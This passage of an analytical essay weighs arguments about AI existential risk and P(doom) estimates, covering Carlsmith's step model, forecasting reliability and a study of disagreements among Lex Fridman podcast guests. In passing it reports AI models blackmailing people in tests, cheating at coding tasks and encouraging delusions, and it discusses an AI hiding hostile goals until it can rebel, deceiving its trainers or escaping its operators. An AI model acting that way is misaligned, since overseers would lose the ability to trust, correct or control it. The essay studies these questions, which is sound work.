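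The comparison leaves out the training. A closer comparison is a shop assistant who is paid to smile. Her customers learn little about her character from the smile, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say, but they also have no reason to suspect her of murder, as Barnett and colleagues would say. To suspect an AI, we need some other reason to think its goals are dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of bad behaviour in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions. They also cite Grok, a chatbot from Musk's xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is recognisably human, since Hitler was a human being. S.K. replies that almost no human would turn into MechaHitler merely because they were told not to avoid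 politically incorrect claims, and adds that GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals that nobody has explained.

Barnett and colleagues' own theory of "human drives" is also hard to test. People have done and written almost everything imaginable, so almost anything a chatbot does will resemble something human. Whether an AI's drives are called human or alien matters less than both sides suggest, because human drives can be dangerous too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a human who became superintelligent would pose a high risk of disaster, and wished Barnett and colleagues had answered the best version of the argument, in which an AI's goals need only differ from ours. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien preferences, and that a critic is entitled to answer what they wrote.

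### Predicting the end but not the way there

Yudkowsky answers the charge much as he answered Wolfram, by saying that the end can be easier to predict than the steps before it. Defenders of this answer cite a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. They also point to the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves.

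These examples show that such predictions are possible, but physicists have observed vast numbers of atoms, and Stockfish has a long record of winning. Barnett calls the answer a cop-out because there is no comparable theory or record showing that superintelligence ends in extinction. Another critic points out that an astronomer who knows an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. If Yudkowsky's theory implies that extinction is nearly certain, it should also yield at least some confident predictions about the years before.

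It has produced some predictions, but not of the right kind. In 2007 an essay on his institute's website argued that an AI without a body could make money, charm people and perhaps prove the Riemann hypothesis. This prediction has held up well, but as a commenter who went through the essay observes, it couldn't have failed, because a later chatbot might have charm even if today's had none.

Both sides have to accept that if observing something would support a theory, failing to observe it counts against the theory, at least a little. In the earlier example, the July attack on Hugging Face raised someone's confidence in the proponents' view from 10% to about 18%. On the same assumptions, a year without an incident should have lowered it from 10% to about 4%. Proponents who would have ignored such a year can't use the attack as evidence.

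One defender of Yudkowsky argues that the charge applies equally to his opponents. People who expect AI to become ever more capable make the same predictions until the end, whether or not they think it will then kill everyone. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who predicts nothing more. But Barnett and colleagues also expect developers to keep finding problems while AI is still weak enough to correct, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when language models became much more obedient.

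Yudkowsky and Soares think learning from mistakes will stop working once an AI is able to kill everyone. They say there will be only "one try", because from then on the AI must never want to do it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which also couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time at such intermediate levels of power, where people can notice mistakes and survive them.

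But a long approach helps only if the dangerous flaws show up during it. S.K. points out that an AI may not rebel until it knows it can succeed, so both theories predict good behaviour from a weak system. S.K. illustrates the danger with the story in *AI 2027*, even though the people being answered had complained about fiction. The point is still sound, and it means that watching an AI's behaviour may never show which theory is right.

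To find out who is right without waiting for a superintelligence, researchers would have to learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree now that they would become much less confident if such methods kept finding, in model after model, the goals that developers had intended. Barnett and colleagues could agree that hidden goals surviving repeated attempts to remove them would count against their view.

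Another reply on the forum was that a logical argument is evidence too. If we can work out how a model might deceive the people training it, we should worry that a more capable model will work it out as well. This is a good reason to study deception and look for signs of it, but it doesn't show that deception will happen, let alone that it will kill everyone.

### The alien fleet

Byrnes thought Mitchell was asking for a mathematical model already checked against data, and he used an example to argue that this is too much to ask. Suppose astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships coming a little closer to Earth each year. Nobody has a tested model of alien invasions, but it would be absurd to call the chance that the aliens will wipe us out negligible. If a model based on how often one species on Earth has wiped out another is good enough for the aliens, Byrnes argued, it is good enough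 for AI, which he expects to have much in common with a new intelligent species.

The example is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks a danger without a tested model must be tiny. It doesn't show how large the danger from AI is, and it differs from AI in two important ways. Everyone in the story can see the ships through a telescope, whereas people still argue about whether superintelligence is coming. The aliens have also travelled between stars, so we already know they are far more capable than we are.

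The bigger difference is that people are building AI themselves. In a closer story, companies build the fleet in their own shipyards and launch slightly more powerful ships each year. Most of the ships carry cargo and follow orders, but a few have broken into other companies' harbours. A sceptic would say that the builders learn from every launch. A proponent would say that none of the ships so far could have conquered the Earth, so their record is little evidence about one that could. Readers will probably disagree about the danger in this version, so it describes the debate more accurately but is less persuasive as an example.

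Even in Byrnes's version, where the danger is clearly worth studying, it isn't clear what people should do about it. Firing on the fleet, for example, could start a war with visitors who had come to trade.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated AI online with three old friends: the philosopher Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. In the late 1990s all four had been active on the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed future technologies. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account of the debate by a self-described member of the "hardline pro-AI camp".

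Yudkowsky's position is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should go ahead with a possibly disastrous activity until someone has shown it is safe. A milder form holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Max More is known for the opposite, the proactionary principle, which the event announcement *AI and Human Change* describes as "progress guided by informed risk-taking". He wants people to be free to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict them.

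More also argued that not building AGI would be terrible, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might help to prevent it. He therefore thinks C in the formula is very high. Suppose that ageing kills 40 million people a year, that a one-year pause would delay a cure by a year, and that an AI catastrophe would kall all eight billion people alive. If the pause removes a tenth of the risk, it would be expected to save more lives than it loses only when p is above 40 million / (0.1 × 8 billion), or 5%. If there is only a 20% chance that AGI would bring the cure, the threshold drops to 1%.

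Byrnes's estimate is well above both thresholds, so on these figures More's argument shouldn't change his mind about a short pause. The argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause. In S.K.'s example, giving up superintelligence permanently means giving up an 80% chance of utopia, which makes sense only if the genocide would be more than four times as bad as missing the utopia. People lose much less by waiting a few years, unless they die in the meantime.

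More's argument is also a problem for the strong precautionary principle, because nobody can show that a ban is safe either. If building AGI might kill everyone and not building it might leave everyone to die of old age, a rule against possible disasters forbids both. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) similarly reports More as saying that too much caution does existential harm itself. The two harms are not quite equal, though, because people who die of old age can leave descendants and humanity can still decide to build AGI later, while extinction is irreversible.

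Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. According to Mindplex, he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Suppose such a war were certain and would kill 100 million people, and the treaty halved the risk of extinction. The treaty would then be worth it by the formula whenever p was above 2.5%. Many people with a higher p would still reject it, because they don't think governments may kill some people to reduce a risk to others. The formula adds up losses and leaves out this objection, so it can't settle who has the burden of proof for a policy like Yudkowsky's.

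The others preferred several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as the "Swiss cheese" model because each slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. Sandberg, who takes a middle position, thought the risks were real but that such layers might be safe enough. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures independently, only one failure in a thousand gets through. But an AI that can get past one safeguard by deception may be able to get past all three the same way, and then one in ten gets through. Sandberg's approach therefore makes more sense for systems that fail by accident than for a superintelligence that would find the holes in every layer, which would strengthen Yudkowsky's case for demanding near-perfect safety.

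Natasha Vita-More, who took part in the event and describes it on her website, criticises Yudkowsky's use of metaphors such as the paperclip maximizer. She writes that they leave out the oversight and feedback in real systems and "collapse possibility into inevitability". Her complaint is fair to the extent that the paperclip story shows only how a disaster could happen. But Yudkowsky has other arguments that it would happen, and a sceptic has to answer those too.

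## Possible, not ruled out, and probable

Natasha Vita-More's complaint that metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability" is about the strength of a claim. A proponent may mean that an AI catastrophe is possible, that it is too likely to ignore, or that it is more likely than not. People seldom confuse these claims when they think about their homes. A homeowner knows that the house could burn down and thinks a fire likely enough to buy insurance, but doesn't expect one to happen.

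Many proponents make only the middle claim. Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, gives a 33% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and points out that he therefore expects humanity to avoid one. If Hubinger's "over 10%" means something like 12%, he expects the same. A sceptic who tells either man that people will probably be fine is telling him something he already believes. Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim, at least if someone builds a superintelligence.

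One coherent story is enough to show that a catastrophe is possible. Whether it is too likely to ignore depends partly on what people would have to give up to prevent it. To show that it is probable, a proponent has to show that the disastrous futures are together more likely than all the others, which no single story can do.

### From a good story to a forecast

A vivid scenario makes it easy to go straight from "this could happen" to "this will probably happen". Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would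 follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question also covered a break without an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

*AI 2027* may affect its readers in the same way. An AI that kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030 is easier to imagine than "some kind of loss of control", but much less likely, because the second description includes the first.

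Cowen suspects that disasters have a further advantage as stories. In a passage Alexander quotes, he argues that destruction is easy to describe ("boom!"), while nobody can say in advance how a complicated good future would work. He thinks that the longer people argue about the future, the gloomier they become. The history of the car supports him. In 1900 anyone could have imagined cars running people over, but few would have thought of driving tests, traffic lights, seat belts and compulsory insurance. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that disaster is inevitable, but cars still kill a great many people, so it doesn't show that the danger is small.

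### From "unproven" to "negligible"

Cowen then makes his own mistake. He says that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, calls existential risk a "distant possibility" like every other future, and concludes that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which means inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen".

Alexander considers three better arguments that might lie behind Cowen's. The first is that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the usual rate of extinction is about zero. He replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which by the same method gives a rate of about 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. He replies that if a giant alien ship approached the Earth, thinking of more reasons for the visit, such as buying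 uranium or spreading a religion, wouldn't make it safer. The third is that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had studied the question.

His alternative is less convincing. He proposes that someone with no information about a statement should give it 50%. Like the argument about a hundred futures, this wrongly divides the probability equally among however many answers the question happens to have. Someone who knows nothing about a colleague's car would give 50% to "it is red", 50% to "it is blue" and 50% to "it is green", which add up to more than 100%.

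A demand for a detailed scenario can lead to the same fallacy. Wolfram asked Yudkowsky for one, and Marcus makes a similar demand. Proponents who decline seem to have no mechanism in mind. If they answer, they have to choose a pathogen, a laboratory and a date, and the sceptic can truthfully say that this sequence is very unlikely. Suppose a friend asks how a burglar would get into your house, and you say through the kitchen window on a Tuesday. The friend can be almost certain that this won't happen, but the window still needs a lock. You would have much less reason to buy a lock if you couldn't think of any way in. So sceptics may fairly ask for one workable route, as long as they don't treat its probability as the probability of the whole outcome.

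### Carlsmith's six steps

Breaking an argument into steps and giving each a probability is supposed to prevent both mistakes. The total is very sensitive to the figures. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or about 26%, while six at 50% each give about 1.6%. Carlsmith published his figures in April 2021, with each one assuming that the earlier premises are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
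|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, planning AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
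| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to over 10% but left the report's six figures unchanged, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely.

If the first five figures rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, an increase of no more than 12 points each, the total would be 10.4%. Two people who differed by this much on each premise would hardly notice it in conversation, yet one would think the risk twice as great as the other. Carlsmith's own estimates were similarly unstable. The lowest and highest figures he thought reasonable gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

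Proponents object that multiplying steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which made the overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, but the hurdles were related. A candidate who had cleared the first four was stronger than Silver had supposed, and so had a better than even chance at the fifth. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy.

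The effect can be very large. Suppose six steps towards catastrophe all depend on whether advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, and the chance of that is 50%. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance:

```
chance of any one step:  0.5 × 0.9  + 0.5 × 0.1   = 50%
chance of all six:       0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶  ≈ 27%
```

Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's figures should already allow for this, because each assumes that the earlier premises are true, but he warns that people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which they are. His version with only three premises also gave about 5%, although he admits that he was used to his first answer by then.

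Proponents also object that a catastrophe could happen in several ways. Carlsmith's total covers only one kind, in which AI systems seek power for themselves, and he calls it a lower bound even for that. If five independent kinds of catastrophe each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

Sceptics can answer that the routes are probably not independent either. If all five need an AI that people can't control, good control would block all five at once. Correlation between the steps on a route makes it more likely that all of them will happen, but correlation between routes makes it less likely that at least one will succeed. A proponent who assumes that steps are correlated and routes are independent has to explain why the two differ.

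Sceptics also worry that a listener judges a long argument by how reasonable each step sounds. An argument with six steps that each sound 80% likely can be persuasive, even though its conclusion is probably false. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. His argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses it with are selected for being concerned. But he doesn't think using fewer steps solves the problem, because a short argument can hide conditions that a long one spells out.

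In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates looks at uncertainty about the figures themselves, gives a best estimate of about 1.6%, and warns that "means are misleading". Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 6%, though the risk is probably only 0.1%. Bates is right that the average hides this, but the 6% is more useful to someone who has to decide now, because they don't know which figure is right and can't plan only for the likelier one.

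### Frequencies and credences

All these calculations work only if a number like 5% means something, which many sceptics deny. People use "probability" in two senses. In the frequency sense, it is the share of similar cases in which something happens. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites Graunt as someone the next year's records could have corrected. In the credence sense, probability is how strongly someone believes something. You can give a 50% chance that tomorrow's meeting will waste your time without having counted past meetings.

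Every P(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief, but television viewers may take a figure of 10% for a frequency, as if scientists had watched a hundred civilisations build superintelligence and seen ten die. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that nothing could show such a credence to be wrong. If someone puts doom at 30% and humanity survives, survival doesn't refute them, because they had given it a 70% chance.

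The same is true of a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, whatever the weather does. But a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days that got a 30% chance. Nobody can check P(doom) this way. The essay suggests managing without it, as governments do when they prepare for pandemics, by funding several approaches, preferring cheap, reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harm. This is sensible advice, but governments still have to judge roughly how likely different risks are when they decide which ones to spend money on.

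### Shapira against two Popperians

In November 2024 Liron Shapira argued about this for nearly three hours with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*. Masrani and Chugg follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try to refute them. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how probable a theory is. Shapira, a Bayesian, thinks that reasoning consists of holding many hypotheses with different credences and adjusting those credences as evidence comes in.

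Shapira opened by asking Chugg and Masrani for their P(doom). Chugg said any number he gave would be a gut feeling that changed wildly from day to day. Masrani said he objected on principle to putting numbers on beliefs, but put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. When Shapira then asked whether the chance of human extinction from any cause within a century was more than one in a million, Masrani replied that "numbers are meaningless."

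Shapira tried again without numbers. He said life feels to him like walking on a rickety bridge, and asked whether it felt solid to them. Masrani said it did. When asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis, he answered, "Not in that circumstance, no."

That answer concedes quite a lot, because Masrani was willing to say that one situation is more dangerous than another, and enough such comparisons give a rough probability. Someone who thinks extinction this century is less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack, but more likely than drawing it three times in a row, has put the probability between one in 52 and about one in 140,000. Masrani objected that numbers encourage people to make comparisons they shouldn't. Chugg thought such comparisons were wrong because astronomers have counted asteroids and understand their orbits, so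 they can calculate a risk of impact, but nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics.

The two Popperians were therefore defending a rule about which beliefs should be given a probability, while Shapira mostly wanted to know how worried they were, which Masrani had already told him. Masrani had also said that he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky, was open to changing his mind, and would like to hear the whole argument for doom step by step. Shapira left that argument for a second episode. They spent the first arguing about probability, although none of the five premises in the case for AI risk needs a probability to be true.

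### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can reasonably give probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments relying on probabilities of AI existential risk, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept.

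Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a number in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has no comparable past. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this trend would describe today's technology, not the kind people fear. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of observed small impacts to work out how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

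A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, that forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. But such events almost never happen, so the error barely affects the score. With one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. By the same formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10% would take about ten thousand forecasts, which is still more than most people will ever make.

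This is a strong argument against treating success in predicting elections as a reason to trust someone's P(doom). The show notes for Shapira's Doom Debates episode on the essay, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), blame "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". That charge fits Masrani better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't object to credences in principle. They could be good Bayesians and still think that a government needs more than somebody's credence before it restricts AI development.

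Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions are more open to attack. They say such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that would do good even if the danger is negligible, and the same reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the danger is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing a heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, a position that no theory of probability can establish.

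### Probabilities that evidence cannot pin down

A more technical objection to P(doom) is compatible with everything Bayesians say about credences. One forum essayist calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientists who start from different theories end up with nearly the same number once they have seen the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because every new observation of an orbit brings the estimates closer together, but the essayist argues that the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from AI is not.

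One reason is that, as S.K. pointed out, rival theories can predict the same good behaviour from AI until it is strong enough to rebel. Under Bayesian reasoning, seeing that behaviour gives neither side a reason to change its view. Some evidence even drives them further apart. If a new model finds hundreds of unknown security flaws, one side sees an AI that is better at breaking into computer systems, and the other sees flaws that companies can now repair.

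The essayist also objects to defining doom as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because no one could ever confirm that the loss was permanent. However long people had been powerless, they might still recover a century later. A forecaster can easily avoid this difficulty by asking instead whether anyone will be alive in 2100.

A commenter objected that inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still work out what would happen if a Moon-sized one were approaching. The essayist agreed, because the inhabitants would understand gravity and collisions, but replied that people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The distinction is fair, but rival theories about AI can still differ on things researchers could check, such as whether training removes hidden goals. The essayist proposes agreeing on early signs that both sides would interpret the same way. P(doom)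 would still depend on people's starting assumptions, but the range of estimates could narrow.

### "A dumb meme"

Some of the fiercest critics of P(doom) are themselves worried about AI risk. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports his complaint that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work, and that the number has become a sort of astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Several commenters found that question just as unclear, because it leaves open whose policy is meant and how much risk may remain. The safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his number, saying he wasn't confident in it and that asking for one implies it matters more than it does.

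*Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some meanings of the term, including death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. In 2026 a LessWrong contributor who called P(doom) a "dumb meme" wrote that some people expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand people for study. They put their P(doom) near zero because they take "doom" to mean that everyone dies.

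The same contributor had two other complaints. One is that people copy each other. Suppose you average several guesses at the number of beans in a jar. An expert who would have guessed 5,000 sees that someone has already written 1,000, and writes 3,000 instead. The expert's guess may now be more accurate, but the average counts the first person's opinion twice. Similarly, a dozen researchers who all say 10% may have far fewer than a dozen independent reasons.

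The other complaint is that giving a P(doom) treats people as spectators. As with LeCun's forecast in Toronto, someone who gives a low number may be assuming that people will take care, while a listener takes it to mean that they don't need to. A commenter replied that one person's choices hardly affect the outcome, so an individual can forecast it much as they would forecast the weather. That is true for most people, but not for the head of an AI company. If they predict that rivals won't slow down, they have a reason not to slow down either.

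Shapira, who asks guests on his show for their P(doom), answered that the critics had forgotten how much people disagree. He agreed that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests either reject the idea of such probabilities or give figures like 0.1%. He thinks the question yields only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that this bit is important. His example was Tegmark's debate with Dean Ball, which became much clearer to him once Tegmark had given a figure over 90% and Ball one under 0.1%.

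A gap that large does show listeners where to look for the disagreement. It doesn't establish Shapira's suggestion that the figures caused the two men's views on policy, because people who already dislike a ban may also be quicker to doubt the danger. *In partial defence of p(doom)* shows how easily the question becomes a way to judge the person answering. It says that if someone at a leading AI company gives an answer below 1%, that person probably doesn't know the arguments or may be "dumb in some ways", but LeCun knows the arguments and rejects them. The piece also makes a better suggestion, to ask "why?" after every number, which would immediately identify people like him.

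### What 10% sounds like

In September 2026 these figures reached people who had never heard of P(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported the reaction to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, and included older figures from other well-known people. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Readers who saw both figures could easily have thought they answered the same question.

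Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. A researcher who neither expects disaster nor can rule it out may choose 10% because 1% sounds too sure and 50% too gloomy. People outside the labs are used to percentages based on tested products. If Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, nobody would hear it as an admission of uncertainty. The confusion can also run the other way. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor say bewildered experts.

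Researchers could say more clearly what kind of number they are giving. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks people can calculate from uncertainty they can't. It advises speakers to describe their models before they describe the world. Someone who says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" is reporting what they have been able to think of, while someone who says "We're all going to die" doesn't allow for anything they have missed.

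But the public's alarm is at least partly reasonable. If the engineer gives a 10% chance of a crash, a passenger deciding whether to board today should be just as worried if the figure comes from ignorance about how the aircraft will behave as if it comes from crash tests. The source of the figure does matter for what the engineer should do next. More tests could change a figure based on ignorance to 0.1% or 60%, while one based on crash tests would hardly move until someone redesigned the plane.

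## How much of the disagreement is misunderstanding

Clearing up misunderstandings can settle a dispute only to the extent that misunderstanding caused it. Researchers have tried to find out how much disagreement about AI risk would remain if the two sides understood each other. One team compared what people on opposite sides had said on a podcast, and another gave 22 people who disagreed eight weeks to work out why.

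### Comparing arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman is a computer scientist whose interviews usually last two or three hours, and his guests have included LeCun, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky. The team used three language models to compare the arguments. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models worked in four steps:

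1. They summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, adding premises that the guest had left unstated but the argument needed.
3. They labelled each premise as causal, forecast, factual (what is true now), evaluative (what is good or bad) or definitional (what a word means).
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different guest, and looked for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted.

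Two conclusions counted as contradictory only if the same person couldn't hold both. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk as contradictory. In the remaining 1,656 pairs, an optimist and a pessimist had reached conclusions that one person could hold. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine told Fridman that current AI risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk, but someone who fears future systems could agree with it.

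These false oppositions are far more common in other debates about AI. Only 37% of the opposed pairs on jobs and 26% of those on AI companionship contradicted each other.

For the contradictory pairs, the models separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the pair settled a root. Koçak and colleagues then compared the roots with what the guests had talked about:

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
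|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The two columns differ because the guests often disagreed about the few forecasts they made and seldom about present facts, which they discussed a lot. Definitions account for only 4.0% of the roots, slightly less than their share of the premises, though the difference could be due to chance.

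At face value, these figures count against the idea that the debate is mostly about words. The method can also detect other kinds of dispute. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with its AI companion make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said in another episode that he prefers real human interaction, which doesn't conflict with her figure. The models traced their whole disagreement to values. In the AI companionship debate overall, about 30% of the roots of disagreement were evaluative and 10% definitional, although the sample was small.

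### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The paper's main example from the existential risk debate compares LeCun with Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven disagreements with three roots:

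| Type of root | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems | Systems will keep improving, start to modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people |
| Causal | Many groups will build AI, so good systems can stop rogue ones | There is no second chance after an existential catastrophe |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | There is no second chance after an existential catastrophe |

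The other four disagreements depend on the forecast. LeCun expects, as he did in his interview before the Toronto debate, that engineers will make AI safer as they improve it, and he compares the process to the development of the turbojet. He would also build in a rule such as "obey humans". Yampolskiy argues that lasting safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He also argues that no check can give complete certainty, and that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere. He compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

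This breakdown of the dispute is useful. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable, so they have no reason to argue about that, and a moderator could ask them directly whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one in time. But the percentages depend on how the models sort the claims. Yampolskiy's point about second chances appears opposite two of the three roots, one labelled causal and the other factual, and another reader might count these as a single disagreement. The models also labelled the perpetual motion comparison definitional but the clash between the two analogies causal.

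The two conclusions are also probably compatible. Airlines manage the risk of crashes, though nobody can guarantee that there will never be another. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The cumulative chance is then about 3% over 30 years, which some people would call manageable, but about 63% over 1,000 years. Someone who accepted both figures could agree with LeCun about the coming decades and with Yampolskiy about the long run.

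Chalmers's test would bar LeCun and Yampolskiy from using the words "safe", "control" and "manageable", so each would have to say how likely an irreversible catastrophe is, and by when. They would almost certainly still disagree, since LeCun isn't worried about human extinction and Yampolskiy thinks a general superintelligence would guarantee it. So the models were right that the two men disagree, but the sentences the models compared don't quite express the disagreement.

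### What the percentages leave out

Most of the paired guests never spoke to each other, so the comparison shows whether their stated arguments conflict, not whether they would answer each other in person. Koçak and colleagues point out that a real exchange could resolve some disagreements and reveal others. Two people whose arguments conflict on paper could also spend the whole conversation on an unrelated topic.

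The 4.0% also leaves out several ways of talking past each other. The models had instructions not to count two claims as a disagreement if both were only about what is possible. They also had to ignore pairs of claims that depend on the same condition, such as "aligned AI will be safe" and "unaligned AI will be deadly". These rules are sensible for finding contradictions, but they exclude cases where people treat compatible claims as conflicting.

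Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disputes about evidence from other disputes. On the podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims of existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than to science. Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models identified two roots, a factual one about whether the arguments for AI risk can be tested and a causal one about whether those arguments contradict themselves. Koçak and colleagues comment that the two men partly disagree about what kind of claim counts as evidence.

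The most common arguments on each side also show how opponents can talk past each other. Pessimists most often argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate or displace humanity (14 arguments by 12 speakers). Optimists most often argue that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term (10 arguments by 10 speakers). The first claim is conditional and the second is a forecast, so a person could easily believe both.

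There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a single mistake about one guest could affect about a hundred pairs. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries and didn't check the later decisions about who contradicted whom. The summaries also leave out Fridman's side of the conversation and most of the back-and-forth. If he asked a guest what "intelligence" meant, the text used in later steps might not show that he had needed to ask.

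### Eight weeks of argument

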